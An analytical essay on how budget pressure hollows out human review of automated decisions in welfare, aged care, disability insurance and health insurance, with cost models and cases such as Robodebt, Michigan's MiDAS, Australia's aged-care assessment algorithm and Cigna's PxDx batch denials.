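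Some researchers are less pessimistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal will reoffend. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is a fair objection to some of the older evidence, but it rests on 13 studies, and the pathologists were also experts working in their own field. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss in the 2024 meta-analysis disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included, but judging by the 2026 update, that improvement seems to have been temporary.

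*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works only if the person has the power to act, access to the relevant information, self-control and the will to do the job properly. Overload plausibly damages several of these at once, because reviewers don't have time to open the files and get too tired to care what is in them. If so, poor results may be a reason to try repairing the job before abolishing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops that tried to do this by asking experts what they would need to oversee an AI that grades tests. The experts worked without direct time pressure, however, so we don't know whether a well-designed job would still work after a staffing cut.

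I think the most important reply is that the experiments leave out a reviewer's ability to gather new information. A person looking at the same tissue image as a program can add only judgement, but a benefits reviewer can also phone the claimant and learn about a hospital stay that was never in the data. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should be judged by the final decisions and their consequences, compared with what the agency would otherwise have done. For a budget cut, this means comparing outcomes when ten reviewers work with the software and when seven do, which none of these experiments did.

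### The capacity rule

However capable reviewers are, the number of cases multiplied by the hours each case needs must not exceed the hours they have available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of cases, L is the reviewer time per case at the required depth, and C is the total reviewer time. If V × L exceeds C, either some cases go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review.

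Suppose an agency reviews 20,000 automated refusals a year, and a sound review takes 45 minutes. The reviews take 15,000 hours in total. If each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework, after leave, sickness, training and meetings, the agency needs ten reviewers. That leaves it with no spare capacity, so if one reviewer were absent for a year, 2,000 cases would have no reviewer.

If the agency cuts the team to seven, the reviewers have 10,500 hours a year between them. The agency can give every case 31.5 minutes, or keep to 45 minutes and leave 6,000 cases a year unreviewed. I expect most agencies to drift towards shorter reviews, because cutting 13.5 minutes from each review is easier to hide than leaving 6,000 files unread.

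The cost of leaving files unread is easier to estimate. If the software is wrong in 8% of cases, the 6,000 unread files contain 480 errors. If reviewers would have caught and corrected 70% of those, the cut leaves 336 errors in place that they would have fixed. If the cut saves $285,000 a year, it loses money overall once the average such error costs the agency, the claimant and everyone else more than about $850 in total. A wrongly refused benefit could easily cost more than that within a few months.

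Nobody can know in advance how far the catch rate will fall if reviews are shortened. Seven reviewers who spend 45 minutes on each of 14,000 cases would correct 784 of the year's 1,600 errors. To match this by spending 31.5 minutes on each of the 20,000 cases, they would need to catch 49% of errors. If they would catch fewer, the agency would do better to give 14,000 cases the full 45 minutes and admit that it isn't reviewing the other 6,000.

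Whether the cut saves money depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, leaving 6,000 cases unreviewed lets just 96 more errors stand, and the cut saves money unless an error costs more than about $2,970. Green's evidence suggests a further adjustment, because reviewers also wrongly override some correct decisions. The last column of the table assumes that they override 1% of correct decisions and that each wrong override costs as much as a missed error.

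| Catch rate | Extra errors that stand after the cut | Cost per error at which the cut loses money | The same, if reviewers also spoil 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 336 | about $850 | about $1,010 |
| 50% | 240 | about $1,190 | about $1,540 |
| 20% | 96 | about $2,970 | about $6,990 |

If reviewers caught 20% of wrong decisions but also reversed 2% of correct ones, they would do more harm than good. Whether Green's objection applies to an office therefore depends on these two rates, which an agency can measure.

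This calculation makes review look less worth keeping the worse it already is. An agency that has overloaded its reviewers for years, so that they catch fewer errors, can use the low catch rate to justify more redundancies. Before it does, it should test whether the reviewers perform badly because they are short of time, for example by giving them the full 45 minutes on a random set of cases and seeing whether they find more errors.

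The agency's own statistics can mislead it too. Naito points out that an institution responds to the errors it observes, which are only the ones its reviewers find. In the invented agency, corrections fall from 1,120 a year under full review to 784 after the cut. On a performance report, this drop could look like an improvement in the software.

Naito also doubts that hiring can solve the problem. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.3). Naito has in mind fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can submit AI-written material in any quantity. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Hiring can keep up in a child benefit office, where the caseload is far more stable because the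 number of children doesn't depend on AI, though AI-written appeals could change this.

### Ways to need fewer hours

A deployer that can't afford ten reviewers has several alternatives to leaving cases unread at random. The table applies each to the invented agency, which has 1,600 errors a year and a 70% catch rate.

| Method | Assumption | Reviewer hours a year | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
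| Review of every case | 45 minutes each | 15,000 | 1,120 |
| Seven reviewers, no priorities | 6,000 cases unreviewed | 10,500 | 784 |
| Risk tiers | The riskiest 5,000 cases contain 1,000 of the errors and go first | 10,500 | 952 |
| Random sample | 400 cases | 300 | About 22, plus similar cases that the agency traces |
| Review on request | 3 in 1,000 people ask, all with good reason | 45 | 42 |
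| Better case files | Each file saves 13.5 minutes of searching | 10,500 | 1,120 |

**Risk tiers** assign reviewers to the cases where errors are most likely or most harmful. In the example, seven reviewers check all 5,000 high-risk cases and 9,000 of the others. The 6,000 cases they skip are all lower-risk, so the cut leaves 168 more errors uncorrected instead of 336. Under the ICO's draft guidance, however, the skipped cases count as solely automated, and a UK agency would owe the people affected the full set of safeguards.

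All of this depends on sorting the cases well. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Its experiment covers one task and one model and didn't test the reviewers. One way to sort cases is by the software's confidence in its own answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 low-confidence questions, so low confidence can be a useful warning. But showing people the AI's top two answers did little to help in the cases that most needed a person. Their accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5 points where the AI was wrong, compared with 17 points where it was right.

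A confidence score also can't reflect a fact that the software never had. The passenger-record match behind the Child Benefit errors would have scored as completely certain for the mother who came home through Dublin. It is safer to sort cases by what a mistake would do to the person and by known gaps in the data, such as journeys across the Irish land border.

Light review tiers tend to take in more kinds of case over time. The Board of Immigration Appeals had such a tier before 2002. Appeals had doubled from 14,233 in 1994 to 28,146 in 1998, and the Justice Department's *streamlining appeals process 1999* (1999) let a single member affirm without an opinion if the judge's result was correct and any errors were harmless. It excluded asylum appeals. Legomsky thinks the change clearly improved productivity. Three years later, Ashcroft extended it to asylum cases and made single-member review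 the norm. An agency that sets up a light tier should decide in advance what evidence it would need before adding more kinds of case, because a backlog will always seem like a sufficient reason.

Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with US agencies, warned against requiring too much review in a letter to the White House budget office. A draft memorandum would have required human review, appeals and opt-outs for almost any AI connected with government benefits. RegLab feared that special AI appeals could "bring a system to its knees". Its extreme example was the Postal Service, which began to adopt character-recognition machines in 1965 and could hardly let people opt out of them. RegLab wanted agencies to fit the procedure to the risk, and to use their existing appeals instead of building a second system for AI.

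The capacity rule supports them. If 5% of the invented agency's 20,000 claimants also appealed against the tool that scans their forms, this would take another 750 hours, or half of one reviewer's time, away from cases where the refusal itself is wrong. Still, low-risk tools aren't always easy to recognise. Stanford RegLab lists document summaries among the promising lower-level uses, but a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter can decide a disability claim. An ordinary appeal is enough to catch this only if the reviewer reads the original documents.

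**Sampling** takes relatively little time and lets the agency estimate how often the software is wrong. Reviewing 400 random cases takes 300 hours. If the true error rate is 8%, a perfect reviewer would find about 32 errors, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would find only about 22, and the agency would underestimate the error rate, so it should assign this work to its best reviewers and give them extra time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sampling cases in which reviewers agreed with the software, to find out whether they were rubber-stamping. The RegLab letter suggests comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set made without AI.

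Reviewing a sample directly helps very few people. It is useful mainly because it can expose a fault that affects thousands, provided that the agency then looks for the other people affected. If the agency finds the Dublin problem in three files and corrects only those, it has wasted most of the effort.

**Review on request** needs the fewest hours because hardly anyone asks for it. If the agency's claimants objected as rarely as HealthCare.gov customers, it would get 60 requests a year, which would take 45 hours to handle. Even if all 60 people were right, at least 1,540 errors would remain. Green adds that the burden falls on people who have already suffered the harm. Review on request is indispensable as a supplement to checking decisions beforehand, since the claimant often has the missing fact. If it replaces those checks, it saves money mainly by leaving errors uncorrected.

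**Better case files** are the only option in the table that saves hours without giving up corrections. A reviewer may spend much of the 45 minutes looking for a missing letter or retyping a scanned form. If the agency could cut 13.5 minutes of this work from each case, seven reviewers could do the work of ten. Stanford RegLab describes tools that might help, including software that makes paper records searchable, finds evidence in long medical files or flags possible errors in draft decisions.

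The time saved has to come from searching for information, not from thinking about the case. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and a reviewer who starts from a machine-written summary with a recommended outcome may give that recommendation similar weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises making reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which uses up some of the time that the better file saved. An agency should therefore time its reviewers with the new files, and check that they still catch as many errors, before it gives up the three posts.

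## How budget cuts remove review in government

The most obvious way for a government to remove human review is to dismiss the reviewers. It can also keep the staff but forbid them to change the result, offer an appeal that can't address the error, or pass a law that lets software make future decisions. Some of these changes are hard to see from outside. Saving money was plainly the aim in some of the cases below, though in others that is only a reasonable guess.

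### Removing the staff who check

Centrelink, the service that pays Australian welfare benefits, has long compared the earnings recipients report with those employers report to the tax office. Before 2016 this turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff had time to look into only about 20,000 and chose the ones that seemed most serious. An officer would try to find out when the person had earned the money, if necessary by asking the employer for pay records. The dates mattered because Centrelink calculated benefits by the fortnight, whereas the tax office had annual totals.

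The Robodebt scheme automated most of this work from 2016. Software sent recipients letters asking them to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years after the job had ended. If someone didn't supply the missing payslips, the software generally spread the year's income evenly across the fortnights. It then issued a demand for repayment of any benefit that looked excessive based on this average.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The software averages her income to A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. She owes nothing, as an officer with her payslips would have noticed. Officers had sometimes used averages too and could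 make the same mistake, but they handled far fewer cases and could ask the employer for the facts.

In its May 2015 budget, before the scheme had proved itself, the government expected to save about A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare compliance measures centred on the scheme. Saving that much depended on pursuing far more discrepancies than officers could have checked. By late 2016 the software was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously handled in a year. Outsiders noticed this jump in volume first, and recipients and journalists were complaining about it by that Christmas, almost three years before the government conceded in court that a debt based on averages was unlawful.

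By then the scheme had produced unlawful demands for about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission that investigated it estimated that running and unwinding it cost roughly A$970 million, against about A$400 million in savings. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation. Checking all 300,000 discrepancies by hand would also have been expensive, but Centrelink could have kept pursuing only as many as its staff could check instead of relying on averaging.

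Michigan's unemployment agency had made a very similar mistake three years earlier with MiDAS, a fraud-detection system it launched in October 2013. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March then appeared to have hidden earnings. The agency treated many of these mismatches as deliberate fraud and demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the benefit.

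By 2015 the agency had accused about 40,000 people. The 93% error rate from the later audit applies only to the roughly 22,000 findings that the software made alone.

According to press accounts, the agency laid off around a third of its staff at about the time it adopted the software. Fraud findings rose roughly fivefold, and the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to $69 million in little more than a year. A legislator reading the annual accounts could easily have seen this as a success, because findings increase both when software detects more fraud and when nobody checks its results. Many of the accused learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund.

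### Keeping the staff and forbidding them to override

Support at Home, an Australian aged-care programme, pays for help such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay out of institutions. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. A second official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision. Both officials are still part of the process, but since 1 November 2025 neither has been allowed to change the level of ongoing home support that the first algorithm sets.

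The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports a Senate hearing at which independent senator David Pocock asked health department officials what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, answered that the delegate was "a point of check and balance". The delegate confirms that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and the answers describe the person accurately. In Atkinson's account, the delegate decides to run the algorithm, and its output "is not the decision taken by the assessor".

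This is nominal review of the funding level, because no one who sees the result has the authority to change it. Assessors lack this authority even though they are trained clinicians who have usually met the applicant (about 24% of assessments took place by phone) and can spend up to three hours assessing someone with complex needs. They can also write free-text notes, which they later use for the support plan, but the algorithm doesn't take these as input, so an observation that fits none of the tool's questions can't affect the funding level.

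Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that in October 2025 officials prepared talking points to introduce the rule in calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. If the tool recommended level 5, the assessor had to accept it. The prepared answer on whether assessors could override the tool for Indigenous applicants began with "No". Assessors could still override it to recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life support, or a place in residential care.

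The override button stayed in the software, but anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors used the button and to raise improper use with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts those contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years. An organisation that depends on such a contract has a strong reason to discourage its staff from using the button, even though the department promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

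The government kept paying for the visits, the training and the second signature, so counting assessors would not have revealed a problem. The change appeared in the November edition of the assessment manual, which narrowed the grounds for an override, and later in conversations where an assessor told a family that she disagreed with the result but could do nothing about it. The number of overrides would have been another sign, but officials at the hearing couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged an outcome.

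The department had tested parts of this system with a human in charge. In 2022 it ran a small trial with Flinders University, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override it. In 2023 it collected 22,002 assessments of real applicants over three months. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether those data were good enough to build a classification system, mainly one that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024-25. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. It excluded from its review the question of whether the tool was good enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker".

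The department nevertheless cited those 22,000 assessments in its talking points, in answer to assessors who asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. That answer is weak because the trial collected data to build the algorithm, and an algorithm can fit its data well and still misjudge people whose circumstances are rare in the data. Fewer than 3% of the trial's assessments had used the scales for incontinence or depression in old age, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that a Senate hearing later heard that the government never trialled the algorithm before the rollout, and had promised assessors an override in early guidance.

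### The department's case against discretion

The department had a serious reason for limiting discretion. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of access to home support, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, assessors approved about 20 to 25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had been given more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion unspent in the old packages.

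Differences in health could explain some of the gap between 25% and 60%, because regions differ in age, poverty and how long people wait before they apply, but the whole gap is hard to explain this way. The A$4 billion left unspent is weaker evidence. People may have been given too much, but they may also have no care worker available in their town or be saving for a bad year.

Aged Care Minister Sam Rae made the argument about fairness more directly in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). Rae said that human assessors collect the clinical facts and the automated part only applies the rules, which "have to be the same for everyone". He also credited automation with shorter waits, saying that people had waited ten months for an assessment at the worst point and that the median wait was now under a month. The National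 Audit Office's page gives an average of 53.5 days for October 2025, with about 113,150 people waiting. Both figures may be right, since a few very long waits raise an average much more than a median, and Rae was speaking nine months after the October figure.

Uniform rules remove one kind of unfairness, because two people who give the same answers get the same funding in Perth and in Sydney. But those two people can have different needs, and then the uniform result is unfair to one of them. The department could have reduced the differences between assessors in other ways, such as requiring written reasons for each override, having a second clinician approve it, and investigating organisations with unusually high override rates. It already had a delegate who could have approved the overrides.

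Outsiders can't easily judge how often the tool assesses people incorrectly, because for most of its first year they couldn't see all of it. The algorithm has three layers, which consider in turn what a person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate a case. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official also noted in the email that the published Rules contained the first two layers but omitted the regression equations for the third.

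### An appeal that cannot reach the error

An older person who disagrees with the funding level has 28 days to ask the department for an internal review. By Liao's count, there were 989 requests in the first seven months or so after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the full twelve months of the 2024-25 financial year. Publicity or a larger number of assessments may explain part of the rise.

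The outcomes look different depending on which requests one counts. At the earlier Senate hearing, officials reported about 800 requests. They had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. By early June they had finalised 606. Liao lists 132 decisions that reviewers varied or set aside, 92 that they affirmed, 215 requests that applicants withdrew, and 102 that had no legal standing. These total 541, so the list does not account for the other 65.

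Reviewers changed the decision in 22% of all finalised review requests, and in 59% of the 224 cases where they either affirmed or changed it. The 59% figure is better evidence about the quality of the decisions that reached a reviewer, because a withdrawn request doesn't show whether the original decision was correct. It can't be extended to everyone the tool assessed, since the few people who request a review are unlikely to be typical. Rae told ABC Radio that only half a percent of 260,000 assessments between September and March had led to a request for review.

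More importantly, the review can correct only some kinds of error. Rae distinguished between mistakes in the clinical assessment, for which the existing review was "the right pathway", and cases in which the assessment is accurate but the tool "doesn't neatly capture" the person's needs. The law requires officials to set funding levels by criteria in the Aged Care Rules, so a reviewer who has to apply the same criteria to the same accurate answers will presumably arrive at the same level. The appeal can therefore correct an assessor's typing error but not a fault in the algorithm, which is the error that most needs a person from outside the process.

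The appeal exists, the letters mention it, and reviewers do change decisions, so it is easy to miss that they may have no power over the result itself. One sign is the reasons they give for changing decisions. If nearly every successful request corrects an input and almost none finds that the result was wrong for that person, the reviewers probably lack that power. Another sign is a high number of withdrawals or of requests without legal standing, which may mean that people are bringing complaints the review has no authority to hear. The review can also take 90 days, a long time for someone whose condition is deteriorating.

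### Attempts to restore the override

In July 2026 the Senate voted to give assessors their authority back. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a bill sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock. It would let a qualified assessor overturn the algorithm's result if they believed it understated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These examples need independent checking because providers earn more when their clients' funding is higher, but advocates for older people had also received hundreds of complaints.

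Only the governing Labor party voted against the bill, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). On the morning of the vote, Rae offered a narrower remedy. A delegate who thought the tool had failed to capture a complex case could refer it to the head of the health department, called the System Governor in the Act, who could then use discretion. Families would keep the ordinary review but, in Rae's preferred version, could not start a referral themselves.

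The government had already made smaller concessions. Delegates could send back a completed assessment if they found an error, and in June the government gave people with motor neurone disease a separate priority pathway because the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were declining. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, called that pathway a confession that the tool didn't work. The pathway is at least evidence of a known gap, but it covers only one diagnosis, and people with other illnesses that progress quickly may need one too.

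Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* pointed out on the day of the Senate vote that Labor has the numbers in the House of Representatives to block the bill. The government used those numbers and moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Labor senator Anita Green had argued that an "unfettered discretion" would undermine fairness and slow access to care.

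The claim about speed is doubtful. An assessor who has spent three hours with someone needs only a little longer to record a disagreement. Applicants also waited much longer for funding after an assessment than for the assessment itself. In June 2026, the wait for funding was seven to eight months for standard-priority applicants. Overrides could lengthen those waits if more people qualified for expensive care and the government didn't fund more places, but the cause would be a shortage of money, which overrides would only make more visible.

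EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The Ombudsman also said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The main proposal was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests.

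The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments as evidence of testing, along with more than 200,000 further assessments from 2024-25 that had led to changes in the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The investigation didn't test whether the tool's clinical results were correct, so it supports the complaint about missing authority much better than any claim about how many people got too little.

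The department only "noted" the proposal for a new override power and pointed to its own escalation route. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. In an interim report in November, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, sensibly cautions that an override doesn't repair the scoring that made it necessary. As of December 2026, the ban on changing an ongoing funding level still stands.

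### Writing automation into a savings law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In August 2026 Parliament passed a law to restrain its growth, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as Act No. 66 of that year, in force. The government gave a financial reason for the law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) lists the scheme's growth, at a rate nobody foresaw in 2013, as one of two reasons for the bill. Health Minister Mark Butler said the scheme "costs far too much" in the department's *TV interview with Minister Butler, Today Show* (2026), recorded just after the Senate vote.

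The same bill would also permit automated administrative decisions, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry in May that the bill would let the head of the NDIS agency automate a broad range of administrative action, including many types of decision. The institute thought careful use of automation could benefit the scheme.

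Parliament later changed the bill described here. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says that the July amendments aimed to strengthen safeguards for participants. After further feedback, the government agreed to more changes, which the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises. The Act as passed, rather than the submissions and briefings from May and June, is therefore the place to start when checking what a participant can now challenge.

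The effect of such a law on human review depends mostly on which decisions it lets software make and what a tribunal can do when it disagrees with one. The law may limit software to matters that a fixed rule can settle, such as whether someone is under 65, or also let it decide matters of judgement, such as whether a particular support is reasonable and necessary for this person. A law can let software make these judgements while still describing them as ordinary administration. A tribunal that can make a new decision gives the claimant an answer, but if it can only send the case back to the agency, the claimant may get the same result from the same software several months later.

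A law of this kind gives outsiders unusually early warning, because the power to automate appears in a published bill before anyone loses a reviewer. A parliamentary inquiry can then ask how many staff will check the results. But the relevant clause may be one of dozens in a bill about prices, fraud and eligibility. The questions in the television interview were about dishonest providers and children with mild autism, and neither Butler nor the interviewer mentioned automated decisions.

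### Calling review unaffordable

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that the department could no longer afford human involvement in AI tasks, which officials seldom say in public. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". The department had lost both staff and contract support, and Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

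Rojas's remark was about IT and security work, such as watching the department's networks, and not about who gets food aid or a farm loan. Even for that work, the proposal called for tools with minimal privileges, a good risk framework, a well-protected network and continuous monitoring. The position is defensible for some of this work, since a human can't approve every response to an automated attack in time. Another official at the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep humans in the loop and argued that whoever gives a tool the power to act is still responsible for what happens.

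The form of the argument carries over to benefits and loans. Rojas started from the staff that remained and asked how much checking they could do. A department that reasons this way about eligibility decisions will conclude, after a large enough cut, that it can't afford any level of review, because the cut determines how much review is possible. The alternative is to start from the cases that need review and use the software less if there aren't enough people to check it.

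Two much larger American agencies have combined staff cuts with automation. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also moved more of its phone calls to automated agents that year. Officials said the technology was meant to shorten waits, and denied reports that the agency was permanently closing local offices. A person whose disability claim is denied can still ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before a judge.

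The Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2025 that it expected to lose nearly 30,000 employees by the end of September, mostly through retirements, resignations and normal turnover. It promised that safeguards would protect care and benefits. The department uses software to gather medical evidence for disability claims and prepare the files, but it says an employee still makes the decision.

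Neither announcement proves that human review got worse. Total headcount includes cleaners, surgeons and accountants, so an agency can lose thousands of people without losing a reviewer. It can also keep every claims job and still damage review if it loses the staff who request hospital records or answer the phones. A veteran would probably first notice longer waits to reach someone who can open the file. A researcher would learn more from the number of claims each employee decides per day, especially if it rises while corrections to the prepared files fall.

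### How far money explains these cases

Governments rarely write down that they removed a safeguard to save money, so the evidence about motive varies a good deal.

| Case | What documents or officials state | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The 2015 budget counted the expected savings | Very little, since the target required far more cases than staff could check |
| MiDAS | The agency cut staff, and penalty income rose steeply | That it adopted the software in order to cut staff or raise income |
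| Aged-care tool | The government approved the algorithm in the 2024-25 budget process | That it banned overrides to save money |
| NDIS law | The minister and the memorandum cite the cost of the scheme | That the automation clauses were there for the savings, and not for speed or fraud control |
| US Agriculture Department | An official cites a lack of resources | That the same reasoning has reached decisions about people |
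| Social Security and Veterans Affairs | Both announced large staff reductions | That reviewers have less time, or correct fewer errors |

The aged-care tool is the hardest case to classify. The Medical Republic's summary dates the removal of overrides to the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. Pugh, one of the officials it quotes, said that the decision to use an algorithm came through "normal budget" processes, but when senators asked who had removed the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government". A decision can go through a budget just because it needs funding, so the timing is weak evidence of why the overrides were removed.

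The government's objections to the Senate's bill are better evidence. Rae claimed that restoring overrides would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated, but they show that the minister thought the ban held down spending, whatever its original purpose. The bill would have allowed overrides only where the tool had understated someone's needs, so each one could only have raised costs. Letting assessors correct errors in both directions might have cost less and would have been harder to oppose on grounds of fairness.

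Rae's figure is hard to reconcile with another of the minister's arguments, that the tool fails to capture only a small number of people. If assessors overrode the result only for those people, the cost should be modest. It would reach billions only if they overrode many results. The department would say that generous assessors would do this, while the tool's critics would say that many results are too low. Independent clinicians could settle much of this by reassessing a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's answer, and the review due in 2027 would be a good time to do it. The answer also matters for the budget. *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, a watchdog for the system, lists flaws in the tool among the settings that "all too often" speed up older people's decline. Someone who gets too little help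 at home may soon need a hospital bed, which costs the government far more.

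## How cost pressure removes review in companies

A company that wrongly refuses a customer's claim often keeps the money it owed and faces no later expense, unlike a government that may have to pay for a hospital bed after giving someone too little home care. If the company reviews its refusals, it has to pay both the reviewer and every claim the reviewer finds was wrongly refused.

### What a wrongful refusal is worth

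Suppose an insurer's software denies 1,000 medical claims of $300 each, and 100 of them are valid. A doctor who costs $120 an hour spends seven minutes reviewing each denial, for a total of $14,000, and finds 70 of the 100 errors. The insurer then pays those 70 claims, which adds $21,000 and brings the cost of review to $35,000.

In return, the insurer avoids some appeals. If handling an appeal costs $400 and customers with valid claims always win, each appeal costs the insurer $700 including the claim. At an appeal rate of 5%, the 70 customers would have filed 3.5 appeals, so review saves the insurer only $2,450.

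| Share of wrongly refused customers who appeal | Expected penalty per uncorrected error | What review saves the insurer | Net result for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | $2,450 | $32,550 loss |
| 40% | None | $19,600 | $15,400 loss |
| 75% | None | $36,750 | $1,750 gain |
| 5% | $500 | $37,450 | $2,450 gain |

Without penalties, review pays for itself only if about 71% of wrongly refused customers appeal. HealthCare.gov customers appealed about 0.3% of their denials. At a 5% appeal rate, review would pay for itself only if the company expected to lose about $465 per error in penalties, such as a 1% chance of $46,500 in fines or damages. Losing customers is also a penalty, but people insured through an employer can't easily leave.

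Insurers consider how much money they would lose by requiring fewer advance approvals. At a March 2022 meeting, the insurer CVS recorded that such a change would cause losses "too large to move forward", according to a Senate report on private Medicare plans cited by CEPR, an American think tank. Some of the savings from these approvals presumably came from refusing treatment that patients didn't need, so the remark isn't an admission that CVS profited from errors.

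### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Its PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checked whether the patient's illness was on Cigna's list of accepted illnesses for the test or treatment, and marked the claim for refusal if it wasn't. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

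In total, the reviews took 100 hours of doctors' time. At seven minutes per claim, they would have taken 35,000 hours, the equivalent of about 100 doctors working full-time for those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the period, according to the scorecards Cigna used to track its reviewers' speed.

PxDx mostly handled claims that no one had carefully reviewed before. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims unchecked because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said a properly processed refusal cost a few hundred dollars. Requiring a doctor to review each refusal had therefore protected patients with small bills, because refusing them was expensive. Patients lost this protection once the doctor only had to click, although a doctor's name still appeared on every refusal letter.

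In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a real review had cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. Cigna added the test, although it acknowledged in a presentation that the refusals would create "a negative customer experience". In another internal document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

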